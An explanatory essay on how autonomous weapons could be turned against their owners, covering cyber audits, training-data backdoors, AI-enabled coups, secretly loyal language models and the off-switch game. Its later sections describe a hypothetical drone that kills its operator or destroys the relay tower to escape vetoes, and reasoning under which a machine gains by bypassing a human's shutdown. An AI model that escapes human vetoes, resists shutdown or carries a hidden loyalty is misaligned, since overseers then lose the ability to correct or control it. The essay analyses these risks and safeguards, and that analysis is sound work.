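In nearly all these tests, the aim was to hide something or make the software misread it. Turning a weapon on its owners is harder, because an army can repaint its own tanks but would have to mark the enemy's trucks to make them look like targets. It could more easily create a false target near the enemy's forces, so that the weapon might fire at it and hit them instead. Something similar happened by accident in 2003, when a Patriot interceptor was launched at a missile that did not exist and hit Lieutenant White's jet. Scharre lists such manipulation by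 an enemy, along with hacking, among the possible causes of mass fratricide.

### Taking over the command link

In December 2009, the Wall Street Journal reported that militants in Iraq had used cheap commercial software to intercept live video from American Predator drones. American troops had found recordings on a captured militant's laptop. The drones were sending the video unencrypted, so anyone with suitable equipment could watch it. The militants could see which places the Americans were observing, but there was no evidence that they could steer a drone or fire its missiles, which would have required sending commands that the drone would accept.

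Takeovers of small commercial drones are routine. The NINJA system that British troops used in the Middle East can take them over because many use the same well-known radio systems. A military weapon that checks whether its orders are genuine should be much harder to take over, but its designers may have left a way around that check.

The best official evidence comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reviewed Pentagon tests from 2012 to 2017 and found that nearly all the major weapons tested while under development had flaws that could endanger the mission. In one test, two people got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals and could see their screens and manipulate the system. A third guessed an administrator's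 password in nine seconds.

The operators often noticed nothing. One team went undetected for several weeks. Another briefly disabled a system by rebooting it, but the operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. Some flaws were already known. In one system, the programme had fixed only one of the 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment.

These tests show that people could take control of parts of modern weapon systems, but GAO does not report that any tester made a weapon fire at friendly forces. It withheld the names of the weapons, so readers cannot tell whether any of them was autonomous. At least one system kept out remote attackers but not attackers with physical access. The programmes could also fix the flaws before the weapons entered service. But the testers mostly used simple methods and had only days or weeks, in one case 41 hours, while a foreign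 government could spend years on the same weapon.

GAO's later work focuses more on how the Pentagon checks its weapons than on how easily someone could break into them. GAO (2021) found that there was more testing than before, but that some weapons contracts had no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded them. This matters because a contractor has to deliver only what the contract specifies.

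According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), fewer of the largest programmes completed cybersecurity assessments before key events than in the previous year. Only 4 of 19 programmes on a faster route, meant to take no more than five years, had completed or planned the assessments on the recommended schedule. Most programmes had no strategy for "zero trust", the principle that a network should verify every request for access, even from inside.

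GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's independent test office is also overseeing fewer weapons programmes, down from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. The office's cyber assessment programme went from ten civilian posts to five in mid-2025 and was back to nine by January 2026. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO's conclusion that the staff cuts limit "the depth and breadth of oversight".

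Monitoring after a weapon enters service is also uncertain. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that GAO surveyed officials from ten military AI projects for a report in October 2026, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Today's weapons may well be more secure than those in the 2018 report, but with fewer timely checks the Pentagon is less likely to know whether they are.

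### Suppliers and training data

An adversary who reaches a weapon before its owners do can avoid many of their defences. The clearest example is from September 2024, when thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded, followed the next day by many of its walkie-talkies. The two attacks killed more than 30 people and wounded about 3,000. Israel had hidden explosives in the devices and used front companies to sell them. In February 2025, Russian media reported a smaller case in which video goggles exploded and injured several drone pilots as they switched them on.

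In both cases the attacker added explosives to ordinary equipment. Neither attack involved altering software to make a weapon select the wrong target. That would be harder, because the altered software would have to pass its owners' tests and malfunction only later.

Researchers have shown that an attacker could, in principle, hide a flaw in image-recognition software by tampering with its training data. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained software to read road signs, but added pictures of stop signs that had a small sticker on them and were labelled as speed-limit signs. The software read ordinary signs correctly, so it performed well in normal tests, but it misread more than 90% of the stop signs with the sticker. A weapon with such a flaw could pass every test that didn't include the trigger, which in this study was the sticker. If the trigger were something that friendly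 vehicles already carried, the attacker would not have to mark them.

There is no public case of an attacker planting a flaw in a weapon through its training data. The attacker would need access to the data or to the people who prepare it, and later retraining might remove the flaw. A weapon that kept learning during a war would be easier to influence. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* warns that an enemy could use camouflage, deception and electronic warfare to distort what such a weapon learns, though it does not identify any weapon in service that learns this way.

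The Pentagon has begun to address part of the problem. According to MeriTalk, an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 tells developers to treat AI-written code as unverified and requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to critical functions. Developers also have to record which models and important datasets they used to write or test software. Investigators could use these records to trace the programs that a compromised AI tool helped to write, but they would have to discover the tampering some other way.

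Suppliers can also withdraw something a weapon needs. This is the reasonable part of the claim that American aircraft have a "kill switch", a hidden way for Washington to disable them remotely. The claim spread in March 2025, after the United States briefly stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine. A spokesman for Hensoldt, a German defence company, told the newspaper Bild that a kill switch in the F-35 fighter was more than a rumour, but gave no technical evidence. The American office that runs the F-35 programme denied that one exists, and Belgium's chief of defence said the F-35 is not remote-controlled.

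The denials do not prove that no such switch exists, since the United States would presumably deny having one either way. But nobody has published a document, code or an incident that points to one. It is well documented that most foreign F-35 fleets depend on the United States for spare parts, software updates and the data files that help the aircraft recognise enemy radars. If Washington stopped supplying these, the aircraft would still fly at first but would become less useful over the following weeks and months, so Washington would have little need for a secret switch.

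Satellite communications can stop much faster. Reuters reported in 2025 that Elon Musk had ordered SpaceX to cut its Starlink internet service in part of Ukraine during a 2022 Ukrainian offensive, and that Ukrainian troops lost contact with drones. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. In February 2026, SpaceX restricted service in Ukraine to registered terminals, which cut off many terminals that Russian forces had obtained unofficially. A supplier can therefore disable part of a weapon system during a battle, but it cannot choose a new target for the weapon by cutting off service.

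### Capture and copying

Capture is the most reliable way to use an enemy's weapon against them. Russian and Ukrainian soldiers have often recovered each other's drones and flown them again. They can do this because anyone with a suitable controller can fly a simple drone.

An autonomous weapon may be less useful to an enemy who captures it, because its target library contains that enemy's equipment. A captured Harpy launched unchanged, for example, would probably search for the enemy's own radars. To use it against its original owner, the enemy would have to replace the library, which the designers can make difficult with encryption.

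Copying a captured weapon takes longer, but it lets an adversary build more of them. In 1958, a Taiwanese fighter hit a Chinese jet with an American Sidewinder missile that failed to explode. China passed the missile to the Soviet Union, whose engineers copied it as the K-13, and North Vietnamese pilots later fired K-13s at American aircraft. In 2014, Iran displayed what it called a copy of the captured American RQ-170 drone. In 2018, Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, and said its design was based on the RQ-170.

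The American LUCAS drone, in turn, imitates Iran's Shahed. Copies can draw on stolen information as well as captured hardware. ITPro's *US military weapons systems found to have vulnerabilities* mentions a hacker who stole files about a lethal drone from the US Air Force in 2018. The hacker never controlled a drone, but such files can help someone build a copy or find a weakness.

That second use may matter more for autonomous weapons. Eckersley points out that a recognition network is much easier to mislead for someone who can inspect it. One captured drone with a readable computer could therefore help an enemy deceive every drone that runs the same software. Officials say Ukrainian specialists read the computer of the Zaporizhzhia drone. If so, they could test camouflage and decoys against its network in a laboratory.

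### Why it is harder to re-aim a weapon than to disable it

An attacker can disable a weapon by breaking just one thing it depends on, such as its radio link, navigation or computer. To turn it against its owners, the attacker must get access, send instructions the weapon accepts, get past its limits on targets and areas, find it armed and with its owners in range, and keep them from stopping it.

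Suppose, only to illustrate the difference, that an attacker has three independent ways of disabling a weapon, each with an even chance of success. The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%.

If re-aiming takes the five steps above, and each also has an even chance, the chance that all of them work is

0.5⁵ ≈ 3%.

Attackers also have a reason to prefer disabling an enemy's weapons to turning them on their owners. Secret access to the weapons is valuable only until the enemy discovers it. If a drone attacks its own base, the owners will ground the others and look for the cause. An attacker could instead wait and shut down the whole fleet on the first day of an invasion, or keep the access secret and track the fleet's movements.

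Autonomy removes some of the difficulty, though. Someone who hijacks a remotely piloted drone has to fly it to its new target and maintain the link all the way. With an autonomous weapon, he might need only to change the target list or the permitted area. The weapon would then search and aim by itself, even if he lost contact with it. The steps are also less independent than assumed in the calculation, because an attacker who controls the operator's console has completed several of them at once.

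### What could make a takeover more likely

Shared software lets an attacker reuse the same work against many weapons. Eckersley argues that someone who can seize one drone or gun with automated targeting may be able to seize all of them. Suppose it costs $10 million to find and prepare a way into one type of drone. Against a fleet of ten, that is $1 million per drone, and shooting them down would be cheaper. Against a fleet of 5,000, it is $2,000 per drone, much less than the $35,000 that a LUCAS costs. The Pentagon's new software instruction makes reusing existing code the default, which saves money but may put the same flaw in more weapons.

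Repairing shared software can be slow, although in theory it can be done everywhere at once. Officials from one programme told GAO in 2018 that they were supposed to install security updates within 21 days, but that fully testing an update could take months. Some weapons could be updated only at particular locations. The enemy may know about a flaw before the weapons are updated, because software companies usually announce what they have fixed.

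Common control stations create a similar risk, since an intruder who breaks into one can reach every weapon it controls. In 2011, Wired reported that a virus was recording keystrokes on computers at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, from which American crews flew Predator and Reaper drones. The Air Force said the virus was designed to steal login details and had infected a separate support network, while the flight controls had remained secure. If this is right, the virus never came close to controlling a drone, but it did get into a network that supported armed aircraft, apparently without being designed to.

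In a large fleet, each operator also has more drones to watch and is slower to notice when one behaves strangely. Eckersley says that when a weapon's operators are far away, they may also take longer to realise that an enemy controls it, and that they cannot walk over and switch it off.

AI systems skilled at cyberattacks could change the risk of takeover most. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes attackers who already use AI agents to carry out several stages of an attack with little human involvement. In a case from February 2026, a person with little skill used commercial AI services to break into devices that had weak passwords and no second check on who was logging in. These devices were not weapons, but some weapons in the 2018 tests had similarly poor passwords.

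Better attackers improve their chances of re-aiming a weapon far more than their chances of disabling one. If AI raised the chance of success at every step from 50% to 80%, the chance of disabling the weapon in the earlier example would rise from 87.5% to about 99%. The chance of re-aiming it would rise from 3% to

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%,

which is more than ten times higher. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any long chain of steps: an attacker who gets somewhat better at each one gets much better at completing them all.

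AI cannot put an attacker's transmitter within range of a drone, or reach a gun that has no outside connection unless someone carries the malicious software in. GAO also notes that defenders use AI to find flaws in their own code and to search network traffic for intruders. Defenders may benefit more than attackers if they can install fixes quickly, but that is doubtful for weapons that wait months for an update.

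The danger is therefore greatest for large fleets of networked drones that share software and a control station, and smallest for a gun whose crew sits beside it and can cut its power.

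## Misuse by insiders and by those in command

People inside a force already have access to its weapons, while an enemy would have to break into a weapon before turning it on its owners. Even a weapon that checks whether its orders are genuine will accept an insider's. No insider is publicly known to have turned an autonomous weapon on his own side, so most of the evidence comes from soldiers, piloted aircraft and unarmed drones. Much of it bears on how many people have to go along with an illegal attack before it can happen, a number that autonomy might reduce.

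### Who counts as the operators

In April 1975 Nguyen Thanh Trung, a South Vietnamese fighter pilot who secretly worked for the communists, left his formation and bombed the presidential palace in Saigon. His ground crew had fuelled and armed the jet without knowing his plan. A lone insider like Trung may operate the weapon in the everyday sense, but he turns it against its other operators, in this case the rest of the air force and the government it served.

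When a faction seizes part of a force, the attackers include whole crews and sometimes whole bases. During Turkey's attempted coup in July 2016, rebel pilots bombed the parliament and a police special forces headquarters. In such a case, "the operators" must mean the loyal units and the government that both sides had sworn to serve.

It is harder to say who the operators are when a lawful commander gives an unlawful order. A commander who sends drones against a regiment that has refused to obey him is plainly attacking his own force. If he sends them against a parliament or a crowd, the crews who launch them come to no harm. The drones have then turned on their operators only if that term includes the public, to whom the drones belong and whom the force exists to protect. Warnings about AI and coups rely on this wider meaning.

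States negotiating under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have affirmed that autonomous weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for keeping AI systems under legal control. A chain of command protects well against someone like Trung, whose superiors could have grounded him if they had suspected him, but much less well against the person at the top.

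### The argument that machines make coups easier

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over a country. The military part of their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who takes or keeps power by force has so far needed many people to cooperate. Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials.
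2. Those people can refuse, and their reluctance to obey unlawful orders has been a crucial check on power.
3. Armed forces will replace many soldiers with machines, because they fear falling behind rivals who do.
4. Enough of those machines could end up obeying one person. Their designers might give a head of state's orders priority over the law, a developer might build in a hidden loyalty, or someone with far better hacking tools than everyone else might seize them.
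5. A small part of a country's forces can be enough. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other units from intervening.
6. Therefore, a small group could take power without persuading any soldiers.

Forethought also describes how a company or an official could do this without any existing military machines, by secretly building a new robot army.

The argument is a forecast. Forethought states that all of it depends on AI much more advanced than today's, including systems that can fully replace human soldiers. It does not claim that anyone could stage a coup with the drones now in service. But its premises about soldiers concern the past, so they can be checked against what soldiers have done.

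### When troops refused and when they obeyed

In August 1991, a group of Soviet leaders tried to take power from President Mikhail Gorbachev. They included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, so they controlled nearly every armed organisation in the country from the top. They sent tanks into Moscow, where Boris Yeltsin and his supporters were holding out in the Russian parliament building. But officers of Alpha, the KGB's special forces unit, were unwilling to storm the building, and senior army officers stalled. The coup collapsed on its third day.

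Accounts differ on whether the plotters ever gave a final order to attack. If they did not, this was not strictly a case of soldiers disobeying. The case still supports the argument's second premise, because leaders who doubt their troops will obey may never give the order.

A clearer case occurred in Seoul on 3 December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and ordered troops to drag lawmakers out of parliament (Won 2025, *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*). Special forces soldiers smashed windows and scuffled with protesters, but there was no major violence, according to WBHM's *South Korea's president removed from office over ill-fated declaration of martial law*. Enough lawmakers got in to vote the decree down about two and a half hours after Yoon announced it.

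Small delays mattered because the night was so short. An officer in the command that guards the capital delayed clearance for the special forces' helicopters by about 40 minutes because nobody would tell him what they were for. A colonel ordered to remove lawmakers told his reinforcements to wait at a bridge. The Constitutional Court later credited the quick vote partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

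Troops have also obeyed. In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army into Beijing against protesters. The Chinese leadership replaced and later imprisoned him, and in June the troops went in under other officers and killed at least several hundred people. In October 1993, President Yeltsin ordered the Russian army to attack the same Moscow building he had defended two years earlier. His generals hesitated and the defence minister wanted the order in writing, but tanks shelled the building the next morning. During martial law in Seoul, the national police chief sent hundreds of officers to block lawmakers from the chamber. The Constitutional Court removed him from office for it, as The Independent's *South Korea's Constitutional Court removes police chief over martial law involvement* (2025) reports.

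Refusal is therefore a real but unreliable check. It seems to work best when many people can delay an order they doubt is lawful, and when another institution, such as a parliament, can use the time they gain. In Beijing, one general's refusal was not enough because the leadership could bypass him.

### The drone flights over Pyongyang

The closest known case of a government misusing a drone force for political ends came just before Yoon's decree, when South Korean military drones flew over Pyongyang in October and November 2024. In June 2026, a Seoul court found that Yoon had authorised the flights to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *Court details plot to justify martial law* (2026). The court sentenced him and his former defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, to 30 years in prison. Yoon was already appealing a life sentence for insurrection.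 Kauno diena's *Dėl dronų incidento* reports that his lawyers said he neither ordered nor approved the flights, and that they called the flights a lawful response to the rubbish-filled balloons North Korea had sent.

The flights endangered South Koreans even though the drones attacked nobody. North Korea threatened to retaliate and put artillery units near the border on heightened alert.

The Drone Operations Command bypassed the normal chain of command and sent its plan directly to the presidential office. The Dong-Ilbo's *Court links drone operation to martial law* (2026) reports that the head of operations at the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed the mission and that objections continued after a drone crashed near Pyongyang. The flights went ahead, though the court thought there might have been more without this resistance. A few senior officers who understood the plan could slow it, but the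 people preparing and launching the drones had little reason to think they were helping to stage a domestic crisis.

### How many people these weapons still need

A weapon without a pilot still depends on many other people. In 2011, the US Air Force said it took 168 people to keep a single Predator drone in the air around the clock, most of whom were not pilots. An American Patriot battery has about 90 soldiers. Three can run it from the control station during an engagement, while the others move, power, repair and reload it. Even a Phalanx gun in automatic mode needs sailors to refill its magazine.

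These people can stop an illegal operation even if they have no say in what the weapon attacks. In Turkey, the rebel F-16s relied on tanker aircraft to stay in the air through the night, and loyal pilots helped end the revolt by bombing the runway at the rebels' main base. A drone fleet with no pilots would have the same weakness if it needed a runway and fuel.

One-way attack drones need far fewer people at the moment of use. They don't come back, so they need no rearming or mechanics afterwards. In June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases with 117 drones it had smuggled into Russia in lorries. The drivers reportedly didn't know what they were carrying. The attack took about a year and a half to prepare, and people still flew the drones, but it showed how much damage a store of small drones can do once it is in place.

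Even civilians can launch an unauthorised flight. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Former Yoon staffers not guilty of aiding enemy over Kaesong drone flights* reports that prosecutors charged three men with launching drones into North Korea four times in 2025 and 2026. A court acquitted two of them of aiding the enemy but called the flights dangerous, because they could have given North Korea a pretext to attack. The drones were unarmed, and weapons are much harder to get than drones.

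The number of people who know what is going on matters more than the total. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an illegal attack needs 100 people who understand it, and that each independently has a 5% chance of refusing in a way that stops it. The chance that nobody does is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

If only five of the hundred know the purpose and the rest believe it is an exercise, the chance is

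0.95⁵ ≈ 77%.

In reality, people watch each other, so one person's refusal or obedience can encourage others to do the same. But the example shows why plotters lie to their troops, as the Turkish rebels did when they told some soldiers they were on an exercise. Automation could have a similar effect without lies if the only people left were technicians who fuel drones and never see the orders.

Today's autonomous weapons also can't do most of what troops do in a coup. The soldiers in Seoul were supposed to enter a crowded building and carry people out. A loitering munition can kill lawmakers or frighten them away, but it cannot arrest them, guard a television station or run a checkpoint. The argument that someone could take and hold a country without soldiers is therefore weak today. There is a stronger case for worrying about a single strike in which a few people with valid codes and a store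 of long-range drones kill a country's leaders. Such a strike could help an ordinary coup, but the plotters would still need people to govern for them.

### Hidden loyalties

Trung passed his air force's checks while working for the other side. Forethought warns that software could do the same on a much larger scale. In its scenario, the head of an AI company orders the company's AI systems to make their successors secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes the loyalty on, and eventually one designs or runs military systems. The loyalty would have been introduced long before any army inspected the systems it was buying.

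No one has publicly reported finding a hidden loyalty in a weapon. The software in most current drones is too simple to have one, because it recognises vehicles or follows a route and has no understanding of who is in power. A dishonest developer could more easily add a secret key that makes the weapon accept his orders. Foreign adversaries could try the same thing through a supplier, but a developer's employer already trusts him with the code.

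More general AI systems might be secretly trained to be loyal to a particular person. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small language models to favour a particular politician under narrow conditions. Auditors who could only question the models mostly missed this, but checks of the training data caught it. Forethought accepts that secretly planting a loyalty in a leading AI system would be very difficult today, because it takes a lot of technical work that colleagues would notice. It worries that AI will eventually do that work, so no colleagues would be involved who could notice the plot.

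A plotter who relied on such systems would also be taking a risk. A reader commenting on *AI-Enabled Coups* at LessWrong, an online forum, points out that he would have to trust the AI itself, with few people left to help him control it. This risk might deter a cautious plotter, but not one who wrongly believes his machines are obedient.

### Weapons that refuse

One reply to the coup argument is that engineers could make machines better than soldiers at refusing unlawful orders. Fear of a court martial or of losing a pension would not influence a machine, so it could refuse every time.

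O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, propose something like this for AI that exercises government power. They contrast it with "AI henchmen", which would break the law whenever that helped the person they served. Their example is a president who orders a Navy commando team to assassinate a rival. Human commandos would have a legal duty to refuse and could go to prison if they obeyed. Because the threat of punishment doesn't deter software, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan want governments to prove that an AI system will obey the law before deploying it, and suggest that the US Congress make that proof a condition of funding.

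*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) is mainly concerned with AI agents, which it defines as systems that do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. There is some evidence that such systems can recognise blatantly illegal requests. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes a test in which eight language models received 322 requests for help with violating the laws of war, such as by targeting civilians, and most of the models refused more than 90% of them. But the requests made no attempt to hide their purpose, and the paper calls this ability fragile. Even a 98% refusal rate would be poor for a weapon if a commander could reword a refused order and try again.

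A drone has a more basic difficulty because its orders contain so little information. An order to destroy the truck at a certain position looks the same whether the truck is carrying invaders or judges. The drone can check who signed the order and whether the position is inside its own country, but it would need to know much more about the situation to check whether the order is lawful.

Logging orders is easier. A weapon or its control station can record each order, who gave it and when, and send a copy somewhere the commander cannot erase it. In the Pyongyang case, the court convicted the head of military counterintelligence of taking part in a cover-up. According to prosecutors, he had his staff collect a crashed drone and the photographs of it. A protected log would have made such a cover-up much harder. A log can't stop an attack already under way, but it may deter officers who expect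 to face a court afterwards.

There is also pressure to make military AI refuse less. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) argues for "zero refusals", although it concerns soldiers' legitimate questions to text models, not unlawful orders to weapons.

### Who writes the rules

The more serious objection is that a machine that refuses unlawful orders still needs someone to define what is unlawful, and that person then holds the power. If the president's lawyers wrote the definition, the machine would refuse unlawful orders from everyone except the president. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan raise part of this problem when they ask whether a law-following requirement would intrude on the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. They think there are good arguments that it would not.

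The martial law crisis in Seoul shows how hard it can be to judge whether an order is legal. South Korea's constitution allows a president to declare martial law, and the Constitutional Court did not rule against Yoon until four months after his declaration. A machine outside parliament that night would have had an order from the lawful commander-in-chief and no ruling that it was illegal. The soldiers didn't know how the court would rule either, but many could see that something was wrong, and they slowed down.

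Building this kind of delay into weapons may be more realistic than building in legal judgement. A weapon could be designed not to attack people on its own country's territory until a second, independent authority confirmed the order. This rule would work poorly for a gun defending a base against missiles, which has no time to wait, but an order to attack a parliament building could wait for confirmation.

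Such a rule does give power to whoever can change it. But writing a rule years in advance, with several institutions watching, is different from giving an order in a crisis, because the people who write it cannot know which president will want to break it. The rule's protection depends on who controls software updates, since a commander who can install new software overnight can remove the rule just before he wants to break it.

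### Safeguards against concentrated command

Forethought proposes splitting authority so that no one person can direct enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. Lower-ranking officers could each control a small group, or large groups could require approval from several people, as some nuclear weapons already do under two-person rules. Suppose a plotter needs most of a drone fleet, and each officer has a 20% chance of joining him. If one officer controls the whole fleet, the plotter has a 20% chance of getting the drones he needs. If ten officers each control a tenth and decide independently, the chance that at least six join is about 0.6%.

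The calculation fails if the plotter chooses the ten people. In South Korea, the defence minister and the head of military counterintelligence had attended the same high school. Splitting authority works only if different people also control the appointments and no unit can bypass the chain of command the way South Korea's Drone Operations Command did. Both conditions would matter more under American plans for a single command for autonomous weapons.

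Independent audits could help detect hidden loyalties if auditors have enough access. Forethought cites an experiment in which the teams with access to a model's training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. Auditors can also record a digital fingerprint of approved software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and check it against what is installed on each weapon. This is cheap and already possible, but it proves only that the software hasn't changed since the audit, not that the approved version was free of hidden loyalties.

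*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains that audits of AI systems fall far short of the standard in nuclear arms control. Inspectors under a Cold War missile treaty could measure the neutrons from a Soviet missile's warheads to tell whether it was a banned type or a permitted one that looked identical. AI has no comparable measurement that experts generally accept. For now, an audit can catch careless tampering but cannot guarantee that a complex system is loyal.

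Buying from several suppliers limits how much of a fleet one dishonest developer can control. Forethought adds that the suppliers must not all use AI from the same company, since one flaw could then affect every weapon. But Forethought also assumes that a few battalions can be enough for a coup, which somewhat weakens the case for this safeguard. One of three equal suppliers could still control a third of the fleet, so using several helps only if the rest of the force can respond in time. Having several suppliers also makes weapons harder to maintain and gives foreign adversaries more companies to attack.

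Forethought more tentatively suggests a hard rule that fully autonomous weapons may never fire on a country's own citizens, leaving any human uprising to human soldiers. Engineers could enforce part of this rule by programming ground-attack drones not to arm inside national borders, while still allowing air defences to shoot at missiles and drones. A country fighting an invader on its own soil, as Ukraine is, could not accept such a limit without exceptions, and a leader planning a coup would have reason to claim that one applied.

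A purely legal ban is easier to adopt but depends on people to enforce it. Martial law in Seoul failed the night it was declared because lawmakers, protesters and hesitant soldiers obstructed it, and the courts punished those responsible only months or years later. The prospect of punishment can still influence the next officer who receives such an order, but only if launching the weapon requires a person who understands what it will be used for and could go to prison for it.

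## Software that departs from its commander's intent

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference that a simulated drone had killed its operator for getting in the way of its mission. The story spread around the world within days and is probably still the best-known example of a weapon's software turning on its own side, although the Air Force denies that any such simulation took place.

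### Hamilton's drone

The Royal Aeronautical Society, a British professional body, hosted the conference. As first published, the Society's own account, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023), quoted Hamilton describing a drone assigned to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a person giving the final go or no-go. The drone scored points for each site it destroyed, but the operator sometimes told it to leave a site alone. "So what did it do? It killed the operator," Hamilton said. He said his team then trained the drone to expect a loss of points for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

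Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) quotes a correction that the Society added on 2 June. According to the correction, Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and said the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek said the service "has not conducted any such AI-drone simulations", according to Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023).

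Hamilton's correction fits a little awkwardly with his original statement, "we were training it in simulation", which doesn't sound hypothetical. The Air Force also had an obvious reason to deny the story. Full Fact could not verify every simulation that the Air Force and its partners may have run, or find out where the thought experiment came from. But the only source for the story has withdrawn it, and no record or second witness has appeared, so it is evidence only of what an experienced test officer finds plausible. Hamilton himself said "We've never run that experiment, nor would we need to" in order to see that the outcome was plausible.

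### What the drone gains by removing the veto

Suppose the drone scores 10 points for each missile site it destroys. It finds ten sites, and the operator forbids three of the strikes. The drone scores 70 if it obeys, but 100 if it kills the operator and then destroys all ten. Training favours whatever scores highest, so the drone could end up killing the operator without any malice.

If the designers add a penalty of 50 points, killing the operator brings 100 − 50 = 50 points, which is less than the drone gets by obeying. But destroying the tower carries no penalty and still brings 100. The designers could penalise that too, and the drone might then learn to fly behind a hill that blocks the radio signal. Each penalty discourages only one way of escaping the veto, and the 30 extra points for escaping it remain available.

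It would be better to award points only for approved strikes. The drone would then score 70 with the operator and nothing without him, so it would gain by staying in contact. This removes the reason to attack him, but the drone would still score more if he approved more strikes, so training might favour anything that made a doubtful site look like a clear target on his screen.

Hamilton's story also doesn't explain how killing the operator would help the drone. If the drone needed a "go" before each strike, killing him would end the mission, because no one could give one. Killing him would help only if the drone treated the lack of a reply as permission to strike, which would make it what Scharre calls a fail-deadly weapon. Destroying the tower would not help a drone that disarmed itself whenever it stopped receiving a valid signal.

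Hamilton's account implies that the drone's software learned by trial and error, repeating actions that had scored well before. Such software could discover the benefit of killing the operator only if the simulation included an operator, let the drone kill him, and then stopped the vetoes. It would never learn this from a simulation that produced vetoes at random. Software that can reason about its situation is more worrying, because it might work out the benefit of killing the operator without having tried it.

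### The off-switch model

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies the same problem mathematically. It begins with the argument that a machine needs no survival instinct to resist being switched off, since it cannot achieve any goal once it is off. A robot sent to fetch coffee, for example, has a reason to avoid being switched off on the way.

The model has one machine, one person and one decision. The machine can act at once, bypassing the person. It can also switch itself off, which is worth zero, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either allow the action or switch it off. The machine aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure how good the action would be.

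Take a strike that is worth +10 to the commander with probability 0.8, because the target is hostile, and −20 with probability 0.2, because it is a friendly unit. The numbers are only an illustration. If the machine acts alone, the average result is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.

If it defers to a person who always judges correctly, that person allows the good strikes and stops the bad ones, and the average is

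0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

The machine does better by keeping the veto, because the person catches the errors it would have made. But suppose this person still stops every bad strike and also wrongly vetoes 60% of the good ones. Deferring is then worth

0.8 × 0.4 × 10 = 3.2,

which is less than 4, so the machine does better by acting alone. The two options are equal when the person wrongly vetoes half of the good strikes.

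In general, the machine does best to defer when

E[π(U) × U] > max(E[U], 0),

where U is the value of the strike to the commander, π(U) is the chance that the person allows a strike of that value, and E is the average over everything the machine considers possible. The right-hand side is the better of acting alone and switching off.

The result depends on the machine's confidence as well as the person's skill. If better sensors made the machine 95% sure that the target was hostile, acting alone would be worth 8.5 and deferring to a perfect judge would be worth 9.5. Deferring to someone who wrongly vetoed 11% of the good strikes would then be worse than acting alone. If the machine were certain that a strike was good, any chance of a veto would be a reason to bypass the person. Better target recognition therefore weakens this reason for a machine to accept correction.

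Hamilton's drone is an extreme case because its score does not depend on whether a strike was a good idea. It would get 10 points even for hitting the friendly unit. It would therefore always earn 10 by acting alone, but only 8 if an operator, even one with perfect judgement, could veto its strikes.

The model depends on several assumptions that may not hold for weapons:

- The machine aims at what is good for the person, and is unsure what that is. No weapon in service is publicly known to work this way.
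- The person understands the plan well enough for the veto to carry information. If he decided at random, the machine would learn nothing from his choice.
- Waiting costs nothing. In the example, a 50% chance that a hostile target escapes during the wait would cancel the whole benefit of asking.
- Bypassing the person also costs nothing, although a real weapon might find this difficult or impossible.
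- There is only one decision, and the person's choice is the machine's only source of further information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a machine with other sources might disable the switch, consult them, and then decide for itself.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the earlier mathematics to any beliefs the machine might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

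Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend building machines that are suitably uncertain about their objectives. They accept that this involves a tradeoff, since a machine with too little confidence in its objectives is ineffective and one with too much is hard to correct. They also think a machine should sometimes ignore the person using it. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

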